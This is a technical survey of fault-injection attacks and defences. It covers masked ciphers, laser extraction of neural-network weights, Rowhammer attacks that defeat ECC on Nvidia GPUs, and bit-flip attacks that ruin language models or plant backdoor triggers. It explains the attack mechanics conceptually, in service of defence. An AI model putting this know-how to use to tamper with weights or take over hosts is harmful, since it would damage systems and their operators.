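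Masking, the standard defence against power analysis, seemed a cheaper answer. It splits each secret bit into random shares whose XOR is the bit, so that *a* = *a*1 ⊕ *a*2 and *b* = *b*1 ⊕ *b*2. A fault that depends on one share depends only on a random number. But ciphers also have to multiply bits, and the masked product is

*ab* = *a*1*b*1 ⊕ *a*1*b*2 ⊕ *a*2*b*1 ⊕ *a*2*b*2

If a fault flips *a*1 before the circuit uses it, two of the four terms are affected, and the product changes by *b*1 ⊕ *b*2, which is *b*. The result is therefore wrong only when *b* is 1, so an attacker who learns whether the result is correct learns an unmasked secret bit, even though the flip is unbiased and hits only one random share. Dobraunig and colleagues published attacks of this kind on masked AES later in 2018.

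Multiplying by 0 erases an error, but reversible operations cannot erase anything. *Picking up the Fallen Mask* (Toprakhisar, Nikova and Nikov, 2025) describes a proposal by Daemen and colleagues to build ciphers from Toffoli gates, which turn three bits *a*, *b* and *c* into *a*, *b* and *c* ⊕ *ab*. If *a* flips, the first output is wrong whatever *b* is. Different inputs never lead to the same outputs, so the error survives to the end of the encryption, where a single check always catches it. The attacker sees an alarm whether *b* is 0 or 1, and so learns nothing about *b*. A later design called StaTI generalizes this into a property called "stability", which holds for a whole circuit if it holds for the parts.

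RS-Mask, published in 2020, aimed for the same effect by adding a random number to the result of each AES S-box. The S-box inverts a byte in a finite field and maps zero, which has no inverse, to zero. RS-Mask therefore needed separate formulas for zero and nonzero bytes, and a helper signal to choose between them. Toprakhisar and colleagues found four groups of places where a single fault defeats the design. One group consists of gates in the formula for nonzero bytes. The helper signal cancels their output when the byte is zero, so an attacker who sees that the fault had no effect learns that the byte was zero. RS-Mask's proof covered the distribution of the randomised values but not the circuit added to produce them.

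Their replacement uses one formula for all 256 byte values. They simulated single faults throughout the S-box, with 500,000 trials for each input value, and found that the detection rate did not depend on the input. This is better evidence than there was for RS-Mask, whose designers examined only one fault location. But the simulation used a software model of the S-box, and nobody has yet reported testing the real circuit with a laser.

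### Circuits with a guaranteed limit

A proof needs a precise fault model, and the usual one for circuits allows the attacker to disturb at most *t* gates or registers. The guarantee of an error-detecting code does not carry over directly to this model, because it limits the number of wrong bits rather than faulty gates. A code with distance 4 detects up to three wrong bits, but one faulty gate can produce several wrong bits if several outputs use it, as happened in the parity-protected S-boxes of Karri and colleagues.

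Impeccable Circuits, a family of designs that began with work by Aghaie, Moradi and colleagues, gives each data bit and each check bit its own separate logic, so one faulty gate can spoil only one bit of the codeword. With a code of distance 4, the circuit detects any fault in up to three gates, wherever they are and whatever the data. It takes up more area because it contains many copies of logic that a normal design would share. The positions of the checks also matter, because a wrong bit can spread once it passes into the next step of the cipher. Detection alone leaves the circuit open to attacks that use ineffective faults, so a later version corrects errors instead. A code with distance 4 can correct only one wrong bit, so with the same number of check bits, the guarantee covers faults in one gate rather than three.

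Other designs combine redundancy with masking so that one circuit resists both power analysis and faults. M&M, for example, replaces the second copy of the cipher with MAC tags on the data. If the final tag does not match, the circuit uses the mismatch to randomise the output, a form of infection that relies on a secret. These combined designs are large. Toprakhisar and colleagues report that a variant of M&M takes about 3.5 times the area of an AES circuit with masking only, and that StaMAC, a 2025 design that applies stability to MAC tags, takes about 3.8 times. Their own design takes 2.85 times as much, but that figure covers only the inversion inside the S-box.

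After many schemes were broken, designers turned to software that checks a circuit exhaustively. FIVER, published in 2021, takes the list of gates that the design software produces and represents each output as a binary decision diagram, a compact description of its value for every possible input. It then applies every combination of faults that the fault model allows and reports any that changes the output without raising an alarm. SYNFI expresses a similar test as a logical formula and uses an automatic solver to check it. Its developers applied it to OpenTitan, found weaknesses in the AES unit and contributed countermeasures. Because both tools work on the finished list of gates, they also detect when the design software has removed a countermeasure during optimisation.

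The number of possible fault combinations limits what such a tool can prove. In a circuit of 10,000 gates, where a fault can set a gate's output to 0, set it to 1 or flip it, there are 30,000 single faults, about 450 million ways to fault two gates and about 4.5 trillion ways to fault three. Complete proofs are therefore most practical for part of a chip, such as an S-box, one cipher round or a state machine, and for very few simultaneous faults. An accelerator has far more gates, but its multipliers are identical, so a proof for one would hold for all.

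The fault model is the weaker point. A proof that covers two faulty gates is strong evidence that a circuit resists a well-aimed laser, but it is almost irrelevant to a clock glitch, which can cut off thousands of signals at once. For instance, the duplicated AES chip of Agoyan and colleagues withstood a laser but not a clock glitch.

### Reading secret weights through faults

Infection protects a secret, so it does little for a network whose weights are public. Breier and colleagues list misclassification, planted backdoors and theft of the network as aims of fault attacks. If the attacker wants a wrong answer, infection would turn a small error, which the network might have tolerated, into a useless answer. It could stop the attacker from choosing which wrong answer appears, but an alarm does that and also warns the user. Like repetition, infection misses faults in stored weights, because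 both computations use the same faulty weights and give the same result.

Ineffective faults are a concern where the weights are secret. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, in *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models*, give two reasons to keep weights secret. A good network is worth money, and a network trained on medical records may contain traces of those records. *SNIFF* (2020) was the first work to extract weights through faults, and its method recovers their exact values. However, it covers only the last layer and assumes that the attacker knows all the others, as may happen when a company retrains only the last layer of a public network. For a last layer with 10 outputs and 64 inputs, the method would take 640 faults.

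In *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) attacked all the layers of a network whose 8-bit weights were stored in a microcontroller's flash memory. A laser can force a chosen bit in this memory to 1 as the processor reads it. If the network's scores change, the bit was 0. If they stay the same, either the bit was already 1 or it was 0 and changing it had no effect on the scores. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a cipher, because any wrong bit corrupts the output.

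The attacker can reduce the ambiguity by choosing an input for which the network gives several answers similar scores. Small errors then show in the scores, whereas rounding hides them when one answer scores far above the rest. In one of the two networks tested, an input with similar scores revealed 8,438 bits on average, compared with 131 for an input with one clear answer. The attacker can then infer many of the remaining bits. If forcing one bit to 1 changed the scores, forcing a more significant bit of the same weight should also have changed them, unless that bit was already 1. For the weight 125, or 01111101, the faults reveal the two zeros, so the five bits between them must be ones. In the larger test, this inference raised the share of recovered bits from 47% to 80%.

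Most of the results come from simulation. The harder target was an image classifier with about 89,000 weights. Hector and colleagues used 1,500 specially made inputs to recover about 90% of the weights' most significant bits. They then trained a copy of the network on 8% of the original training data, with the recovered bits as constraints.

| | Image classifier | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
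| Accuracy of the original | 79.4% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy of the copy, 90% of top bits recovered | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Accuracy of the copy, 60% of top bits recovered | 40.6% | 64.5% |
| Same answer as the original, 90% recovered | 85.6% | 96.4% |

Hector and colleagues also used the copy to attack the original image classifier. They slightly altered images to fool the copy, and these images cut the original's accuracy to below 2%.

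They tried the method with a real laser on a much smaller network and recovered 90% of the top bits with 15 inputs. The whole attack took three hours, or 20 minutes for the top bits alone. The laser hit the intended bit every time, but the researchers knew the network and had a signal that marked when each weight was being read, which a thief would not have.

Time is the main obstacle for larger networks, because each fault tests one bit with one input. Each run of the small network took 0.15 seconds. At that speed, testing every bit of the image classifier with all 1,500 inputs would take about five years, and testing only the top bits nearly eight months. An attacker could save much of this time by skipping bits that earlier inputs had already revealed, but the method would still be too slow for networks with billions of weights. DeepSteal, an earlier attack that used Rowhammer on a computer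 with an Intel i5 processor, handled bigger networks but needed 12 days on average to extract their top bits.

As a defence, Hector and colleagues multiplied some of the network's intermediate results by random factors between 0.9 and 1, so the scores differ slightly from one run to the next even without a fault. Accuracy fell by only a tenth of a percentage point. An attacker could average out the randomness, but would need at least 1,000 runs per input, each with its own fault. Returning only the winning label should also help, since many faults change the scores without changing which label wins.

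An ordinary integrity check would make the theft easier. Suppose the device verifies each weight as it reads it and stops at any mismatch. When the laser forces a bit to 1, the alarm goes off only if the bit was 0. This removes the ambiguity that protected the network, so one fault per bit is enough. For the image classifier, that means about 716,000 faults, or 30 hours at 0.15 seconds each, instead of five years. To prevent this, the device would have to lock itself after a few alarms or correct the bit without visible delay. Correction has the same limit here as in a cipher. If the attacker forces two bits of a word to 1 at once, a SECDED code raises an alarm only if both bits were 0. Encrypting the stored weights is a better remedy for faults in memory, because the attacker then recovers only encrypted bits.

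## Error correction and refresh in memory chips against Rowhammer, 2014 to 2026

Rowhammer requires only a program that can run on the machine, whereas most of the faults described so far require a laser, a coil or at least a wire to the chip. Kim, Daly and colleagues described it in 2014 in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, after causing errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Their program accessed only its own data, which any program may do, but so often that bits changed in neighbouring rows, which could hold someone else's data. The supply voltage and the clock stay normal throughout, so the sensors on a security chip would not detect the attack.

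To read even one bit, a memory chip must activate the whole row, copying it into a buffer, and each activation drains some charge from the neighbouring rows. GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, is regularly refreshed every 32 milliseconds. The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations between two refreshes that flips a bit in a neighbouring row. It was about 139,000 in the 2014 tests, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, measured thresholds of 12,300 to 15,800 on four Nvidia graphics cards.

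Seaborn and Dullien showed in 2015 how to use such flips to take control of a computer. The usual target is the page table, which records where each program's data are in memory and what the program may do with them. One flipped bit in an entry can give a program access to memory it should not reach, including other page tables. A program that can edit page tables can read and write all of the computer's memory, so it can change a neural network's weights without flipping another bit.

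### Refreshing the right rows

The simplest remedy is to refresh all rows more often. On a GPU, attackers have reached about 110,000 activations between two refreshes, nine times the lowest of those four thresholds, so the memory would have to refresh at least nine times as often. A memory bank (a block of rows that share one buffer) cannot deliver data while it refreshes.

Refreshing only the rows at risk adds much less overhead. Kim and colleagues proposed choosing them at random. Suppose the memory controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of refreshing the neighbouring rows after each activation. With a threshold of 139,000, the probability that an attacker reaches it without a refresh is 0.999^139,000, or about 1 in 10^60. With a threshold of 12,300, it is about 1 in 220,000, and an attacker who keeps trying would succeed within minutes. Refreshing after one activation in 300, on average, lowers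 the probability to less than 1 in 10^17. The method still works as thresholds fall, but it requires more refreshes, and the designer can calculate how many.

Since DDR4, the computer memory that became standard in the late 2010s, manufacturers have built target row refresh (TRR) into memory chips. The chip keeps a short list of recently activated rows and from time to time refreshes their neighbours. This takes little space and requires no change to the processor. But an attacker can fill the list with decoy rows, so that the chip refreshes the decoys' neighbours instead of the rows under attack. Lin and colleagues put the list at 16 entries in the GDDR6 chips they studied, in which each bank has 32,000 or 64,000 rows.

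Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues used decoys against DDR4 in *TRRespass* (2020). Two years later, in *Blacksmith*, Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues caused up to 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte by putting less effort into the decoys. Manufacturers do not publish how their versions of TRR choose which rows to refresh, so customers cannot calculate how much protection they have, although attackers can discover the selection method by experiment.

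### Error correction in server memory

If flips get past the refresh, an error-correcting code (ECC) can still repair them. Server memory generally uses SECDED codes, which correct one wrong bit per word and detect two, but may "correct" three into a different valid word. This seemed adequate against Rowhammer because an attacker looking for three vulnerable bits in one word would presumably flip two first, and the machine would stop.

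Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (2019) that this reasoning was wrong, at least for servers with the older DDR3 memory. Correcting an error made a read measurably slower. An attacker could therefore find vulnerable bits one at a time, while the ECC corrected each error, and then flip three together. This avoided the two-bit error that would have stopped the machine. As in a safe-error attack on a cipher, the attacker learned from how the defence responded to faults.

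Kamadan, Wang and colleagues extended Rowhammer attacks on memory with error-correcting codes (ECC) to DDR4 servers in *ECC.fail* (2025). DDR5 chips also have on-die ECC, which corrects errors inside the chip before the data leave it, but Meyer, Jattke and colleagues produced bit flips in DDR5 in *Phoenix* (2026).

### Graphics memory without error correction

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that Rowhammer works on GPU memory. Their attack, GPUHammer, targeted an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. GPU memory can take up to four times as long to access as a CPU's and is refreshed at least as often, so an attacker can access a row fewer times between refreshes. GPUHammer produced only eight bit flips across four banks, but one was enough to cut a neural network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% because it hit an exponent bit of a floating-point weight.

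Nvidia responded in July 2025 with a notice advising customers to turn on ECC. It said the researchers had found that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). The check bits take up 2 bytes for every 32 bytes of data, or 6.25%, which is 3 gigabytes on an A6000. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that ECC also slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%.

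Many graphics cards run without ECC. *GPUBreach* (2026) gives one reason: people who did not share their card faced no known attack, and leaving ECC off saved memory and time. Another reason is that users may not control the setting. Lin and colleagues rented three of their four test cards from a cloud provider that had left ECC off and did not let customers turn it on.

Three attacks published in spring 2026 showed that unshared graphics cards can also be at risk. Each let an ordinary program take over the whole computer by changing the GPU's page tables and using the GPU to reach the host's main memory.

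| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Takes over the host | Works with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | No | Does not apply |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Yes | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Yes | No |

The IOMMU is a unit in the host that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access. It stops GeForge and GDDRHammer, but many systems leave it off. GPUBreach bypasses the IOMMU through a flaw in the GPU's drivers, the trusted software that connects the card to the operating system, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. Cards other than the A6000 are also affected. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

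ECC stopped all four attacks, because they produced so few flips that two rarely fell close together.

### From single flips to pairs and triples

GPUThor, which Nvidia and the researchers made public in August 2026, produces thousands of times more bit flips than GPUHammer, partly because it activates rows more often. GPUHammer activated a row about 17,000 times between refreshes, only slightly more than the 12,300 to 15,800 activations that the weakest cells need to flip. GPUThor reaches 110,000, which is enough to flip many ordinary cells too. TRR did not prevent these flips. Lin and colleagues found that it probably acts only about once in 72 refresh commands on these cards, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that it acts at every one.

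The team hammered four banks on each of four cards with ECC turned off. They counted how often two or three flips fell within the same 16 bytes, which they believe is the amount of data one set of check bits protects. The last column below estimates how many pairs would occur if the flips were scattered at random.

| Card | Flips in four banks | Flips per gigabyte | Pairs | Triples | Pairs expected by chance |
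|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,000 | 53 | 0 | 49 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 378,000 | 306 | 2 | 266 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,000 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 73,000 | 13 | 0 | 10 |

If *n* flips fall at random into *m* blocks, the expected number of pairs is about

*n*² / 2*m*

and the expected number of triples is about *n*³ / 6*m*². Four banks of the A5000 hold 16.8 million blocks of 16 bytes, which gives 266 pairs and half a triple. The measured numbers are somewhat higher but close enough to suggest that most pairs arise by chance. This makes ECC fragile in a way that is easy to overlook. Ten times as many flips produce about 100 times as many pairs and 1,000 times as many triples. For the 22 flips that GPUHammer produced on the same A6000, the formula gives less than one pair in 100,000 such tests. ECC looked like a complete solution in 2025 because the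 attack was weak.

Nvidia does not publish its error-correcting code, so Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they saw that one check byte covers 16 bytes, or 128 bits. However, a code with eight check bits can correct every single-bit error and detect every double-bit error in at most 120 data bits. Either the real arrangement is slightly different or a few double-bit errors are also mistaken for single-bit errors.

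### With error correction on

The researchers could test only the A6000 with ECC on, because it was the only card they owned. Across four banks, the ECC detected 94 errors that it could not correct, roughly one an hour. It also miscorrected one triple-bit error by flipping a fourth bit, which the GPU counted as a successful correction. The Hacker News reports 11 detected errors and one silent error, from a single bank.

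On these cards, even a detected error ends every program running on the GPU and leaves the card unusable until someone resets it. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, as one study of cloud machines found, an attacker can keep the card out of service 23% of the time. The GPU also replaces the affected row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. The A6000 flagged itself as defective after the ninth error in one bank, which came within 18 hours. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

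They also took over the host computer with ECC on. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on, because nothing interrupted the program and it could continue as in GPUBreach. The detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off, and only because the GPU responds slowly. After finding an error it cannot correct, the GPU lets programs run and use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before ending them. Changing the program's privileges took less than one millisecond. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable positions. The code detected these errors, but the GPU stopped the programs too late. A smart card would have the same problem if it released a faulty signature and reported the fault 10 milliseconds later.

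The A6000 is the only card that anyone has taken over with ECC on, and the 387 pairs and two triples come from tests with ECC off. Press reports overstated the result. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) wrongly described takeovers with ECC on for all four cards, and wrongly said that the 387 pairs and two triples occurred with ECC on. Extrapolating from its 306 pairs and two triples, the A5000 would probably be easier to take over than the A6000.

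### Which memory showed no flips

Lin and colleagues also tried their method on other rented cards. The table adds the RTX 3060 from GeForge.

| Memory | Cards with flips | Cards without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A10, RTX 3080 Mobile, L4, L40, RTX A2000 to A6000 successors of the Ada generation |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 | None | A30 |

HBM is the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs. According to CyberInsider (2026), Nvidia also said in its August 2026 notice that the same method caused no flips on GDDR6X or on HBM2e, a faster version of HBM2. The Next Web also lists GDDR7 among the memories without flips, but Lin and colleagues do not report testing it and leave both it and HBM3 to future work.

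These negative results are fairly weak evidence of safety. The team tested only one gigabyte on each card, with a method tuned to the TRR of other chips. The A10 resisted the attack, but the A5000, which has the same type of memory and is from the same GPU generation, was the most vulnerable card tested, so memory type alone doesn't determine whether a card is safe. The chips on the cards that resisted may use a different version of TRR or have sturdier cells.

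The Next Web, citing another outlet, reported that takeovers can still work on the A100, on which companies have trained many large networks. Lin and colleagues wrote only that a triple flip, if it occurred, could go undetected, because the A100 relies on the same class of ECC. The A100 does confine the effects of a detected error to the program that caused it, which helps against crashes. Nobody has reported a triple flip on an A100. The A30, which uses the same GA100 design, showed no flips, and neither did the HBM2e that Nvidia mentions, which is the memory in the 80-gigabyte A100. But Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues had already caused Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips on a test board in 2023. A takeover of an A100 is therefore plausible in principle, but no one has demonstrated one.

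Newer cards add on-die ECC, which Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs enable automatically if their memory supports it, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. This slows an attacker by making single flips harder to see, but several flips in one word remain a problem.

### Stronger codes and row counters

Lin and colleagues propose three changes to the hardware, none of which an owner can add to an existing card.

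A stronger code could correct more than one bit. Chipkill, which IBM described for servers in 1997, treats all the bits that one memory chip contributes to a word as a single symbol and can correct that symbol however many of its bits are wrong. This suits servers because they spread every word over many chips. A GDDR6 card normally fetches a 32-byte block from one chip, so it would have to spread each block over several chips instead. Lin and colleagues expect this to take noticeably more memory and bandwidth but have not measured how much. A stronger code also leaves the cells as weak as before. The attacker has to find more flips close together, and GPUThor made those easier to find.

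Refresh management gives the memory chip more time to protect its rows:

1. The memory controller counts the activations in each bank.
2. When the count reaches a limit, the controller sends the chip a special command and leaves the bank alone for a moment.
3. The chip uses that time to refresh the rows that it considers most at risk.

TRR has to fit its extra refreshes into the regular schedule, however busy the bank is. Refresh management gives the chip more time for them as the number of activations grows. The chip still has to pick the right rows, so a short tracking list that decoys can fill remains a weakness. The pauses for these refreshes slow memory access, and harmless programs that use memory heavily also trigger them. The pauses can also leak information, since one program's activity delays another. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues exploited this on GPUs in *Not So Refreshing*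 (2025).

Per-row activation counting replaces the short list with a counter for every row, stored in a few extra cells in that row. Whenever the chip activates a row, it adds one to the row's counter and writes the new value back. When a counter reaches its limit, the chip signals the controller to pause, refreshes the neighbouring rows and resets the counter. Decoy rows no longer help an attacker, because they have their own counters and cannot push another row off a list.

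The limit has to allow for a row being hammered from both sides. If 12,300 activations can flip a bit, each neighbour may contribute at most about 6,150, minus those that can still occur between the signal and the refresh. A 13-bit counter can hold that number and adds less than 0.1% to the storage of a 2-kilobyte row. The obstacle is time, because updating the counter makes every activation slightly longer, even when no one is attacking. The protection also depends on the manufacturer setting the limit below the true threshold of the weakest cell, and thresholds have been falling for a decade.

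Refresh management and counting row activations both come from DDR5, which added counting as an option in 2024. Lin and colleagues note that some chips with GDDR6X already use refresh management, and suggest this as one reason why that memory showed no bit flips. The Next Web is therefore not quite right to call both methods future products for GPU memory. The four cards on which GPUThor works have neither. No one has yet measured the overhead of counting on a GPU, whose programs activate rows at a very high rate.

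### Protecting the cards in use

Until better memory arrives, operators have to combine partial measures. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for American scientists, passed on Nvidia's August advice. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but now also recommends a working IOMMU, monitoring for errors and reviewing who shares each card. For work that needs more assurance, it recommends data-centre products. OSG warns its members that ECC is not a complete solution and that a driver update alone will not fix the problem.

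ECC is still worth its overhead. On the A6000, four banks produced 57,247 flips without it and 95 uncorrected errors with it. With ECC on, preparing a takeover took about four days instead of less than a minute, although the last step still took under two minutes. The IOMMU blocks the takeovers that rely on detected errors. OSG relays Nvidia's view that the IOMMU can block or substantially limit the path to the host. That is fair for most of the attacks, but the silent-error attack succeeded with the IOMMU on.

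Keeping customers on separate GPUs protects them from each other. After GPUBreach, EGI SVG, the group that handles software vulnerabilities for a European federation of research computing centres, advised its members to avoid sharing GPUs, keep drivers up to date, and limit and monitor access. But separation does not stop an untrusted program from attacking a machine with a single user. In the takeover with ECC on, one ordinary program had the GPU to itself and gained control of the computer.

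An operator can use those four days to detect the attack by monitoring corrected errors. A healthy card rarely corrects an error. GPUThor caused up to 1,500 flips an hour on the A6000 with ECC off, and nearly all of them would appear as corrections with ECC on. Suspending a program after a few dozen corrected errors would probably stop the attack long before it found a usable triple. The operator has to respond promptly, because Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising. The record of retired rows is less useful, since only detected errors add to it.

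Attackers can also detect corrected errors. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool shows the count to any user, but reading it takes 178 milliseconds. The researchers instead used a faster signal, the running time of a program, which rose from 4.5 to 7.6 milliseconds in their test when the GPU reported a correction. Hiding the count would therefore not be enough to keep attackers from detecting corrections.

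Three bit flips in the same block can still corrupt stored weights. A 16-byte block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, and if the error correction mistakes the three flips for a single error, it changes a fourth bit. The network then uses the wrong values until someone reloads the weights, and the only trace is one more error that the card reports as corrected.

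## Neural-network weights as a target, 2017 to 2026

A few flipped bits among billions of weights may have no noticeable effect or may ruin the network. For a long time, researchers mostly expected no noticeable effect. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) stated that neural networks degrade gracefully and "will not suffer catastrophic failure", because the computation is spread over many units and none of them is essential. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) gives the related reason that networks have many more weights than they need. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) says that fault tolerance was a major motive for studying neural networks in the 2000s, but that methods for improving it came without guarantees.

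### Why random errors looked harmless

Experiments with random errors seemed to confirm the belief. In *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017) asked whether storage devices that hold weights need error correction. They stored each weight as a 16-bit integer, flipped bits at random, and looked for the highest error rate at which a network kept 95% of its original accuracy. A handwritten-digit classifier tolerated flips in 1.2% of its bits, or about 63,000 flips.

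In the same study, a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories tolerated flips in only 0.002% of its bits, and one that tells cats from dogs tolerated only 0.0001%. The smallest network tolerated the highest proportion of flipped bits, although Tajik and Ganji caution that small networks may not be fault-tolerant. Qin and colleagues expected hardly any tolerance with 16-bit floating-point weights, because of the exponent bits.

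Random flips also show only what an average error does, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one.

### One bit in a floating-point weight

In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues flipped single bits in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth, for example from 90% to below 81%. Depending on the network, between 40% and 99% of the weights were vulnerable, and in most networks the share was close to half. For the larger networks they tested only a sample of weights and only exponent bits, so the true shares may be higher.

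Almost all the damage came from bit flips in the exponent, mainly in its top bit. Only flips from 0 to 1 did serious harm, because flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight toward zero.

The share of vulnerable weights was near half because the usual activation function replaces negative sums with zero, including the huge negative sums that a damaged negative weight tends to produce. When Hong and colleagues switched one network to a function that lets negative values through, the share rose from 50% to 99%.

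An attacker did not need to control which bits flipped. In simulations based on the measured flips of 12 memory chips, uncontrolled flips damaged a large classifier in an average of 15.6 of 25 attempts per chip. The program crashed in only six of the 300 attempts, so the operator would usually have had no warning. GPUHammer exploited the same weakness on a real graphics card in 2025.

Storing weights as integers seemed to solve the problem. When Hong and colleagues converted a digit classifier to 8-bit integer weights, no single bit flip could reduce its accuracy by a tenth.

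### Thirteen bits in an integer network

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) showed in *Bit-Flip Attack* that several well-chosen bit flips could ruin integer networks too. They attacked four classifiers with 8-bit weights. Each classifier sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Network | Stored bits | Accuracy before | Chosen flips needed to reach about 0.1% |
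|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

By comparison, 100 random bit flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Using 4-bit or 6-bit weights instead of 8-bit ones made no consistent difference in smaller networks.

Both 2019 results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small by current standards, and the bits were flipped in software, so the experiments did not show that the same flips were possible in a real memory chip. *DeepHammer* (2020) partly addressed this limitation by using only flips that the victim's memory could produce. The attack in *Bit-Flip Attack* also required knowledge of the weights, but *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) presents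 one that does not, so keeping the weights secret is not a sufficient defence.

### Language models

Language models have far more weights, but they are no more resistant to bit flips. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested eight models with 125 million to 14 billion weights, storing most of the weights as 8-bit integers. They measured damage by perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. The intact models scored at most about 25, and a model counted as ruined above 100. Between 2 and 18 chosen bit flips were enough to ruin each model.

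Sometimes a single bit flip was enough. The table compares single chosen flips with random ones in two models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which have about seven billion weights each.

| Model | Perplexity when intact | After one chosen flip | Random flips per trial | Trials in which they ruined the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 15.5 million | 0.1% |
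| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 15.7 million | 3.4% |

A rough estimate from these figures suggests that such bits are so rare that random testing would almost never find them. Each trial flipped 0.03% of the bits. If a single ruinous bit caused each failure, the 3.4% failure rate for Qwen2.5-7B implies roughly 110 such bits among its 52 billion. The rate for Llama-2-7B implies only about three, although that estimate rests on one failure in 1,000 trials.

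Liu and Chen traced the damage to a peculiarity of language models. A few of the inputs to a layer are regularly much larger than the rest, and an error in a weight grows with the input that it multiplies:

change in output = input × change in weight

In the smallest model, one input reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. With a scale factor of 0.01, flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 1.28. The resulting output error is about 7.7 if the weight multiplies the large input, but at most about 0.26 if it multiplies an input between −0.2 and 0.2.

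*SBFA* (2025) reports single-bit flips that reduce a language model's accuracy to near zero. According to *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), a flip chosen on a public language model also removes at least half the accuracy of models that combine it with image recognition. An attacker can therefore use a published model to find flips that damage products built on it. Faults can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, as *TFL* (2026) notes in its overview of earlier attacks.

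### Which bits need the most protection

Because so few bits cause most of the damage, a defender could in principle concentrate protection on them. Choosing which bits to protect within a weight is fairly simple, because attacks on integer networks tend to flip the top bit of small weights, according to *ZeBRA* (2021). Protecting only the top bit of each 8-bit weight covers an eighth of the memory. An attacker would then have to flip the next bit, which changes a weight half as much, and would probably need more flips.

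Choosing which layers to protect is harder. Rakin, He and Fan found that 20 flips in the first layer of VGG16, an image classifier, reduced its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. They suggested that errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones. But in ResNet networks, the chosen flips were spread fairly evenly across layers. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, locate the most damaging 1% of weights in layers that make up a quarter of one ResNet, but *SBFA* finds critical bits in many layers and types of parameter. A defender therefore has to measure each network separately, and may still leave some critical bits unprotected.

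Stored scale factors matter too. Liu and Chen point out that a group of weights shares each scale factor, so altering one changes every weight in the group.

### Faults that accuracy tests miss

A ruined network is easy to notice. More careful attacks change only the answers to particular inputs, or make the damage hard to recognise. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack in which about 50 bit flips make a language model much worse at its tasks while its text remains fluent.

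An attacker can also install a backdoor, a hidden fault that takes effect only when the input contains a certain trigger. In image classifiers, the trigger is typically a small patch in one corner. The network classifies ordinary pictures almost as well as before, but assigns pictures with the patch to a category the attacker chose.

Early designs for such attacks assumed that any bit could be flipped. In real memory chips, however, only some cells flip, each in one direction, and hammering a row also flips cells the attacker did not want to change. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier single-flip design on three ordinary DDR4 memory modules. The unwanted flips cut the accuracy of one floating-point network from 93% to between 53% and 75%, a drop that an operator would notice.

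*ROBBIN* instead designs the backdoor around all the flips that a particular module produces. The attacker needs to know the network, run a program on the same machine, and examine that machine's memory beforehand. The trigger worked on about 90% of pictures on all three modules. In the 8-bit networks, the attack required 70 to 434 flips and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about two to five percentage points.

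The success rate overstates what the flips contributed. On one of the intact networks, the patch alone produced the attacker's category for 62% of pictures when the weights were 8-bit and 49% when they were floating-point. The flips raised these figures to 95% and 90% on the module used for that comparison.

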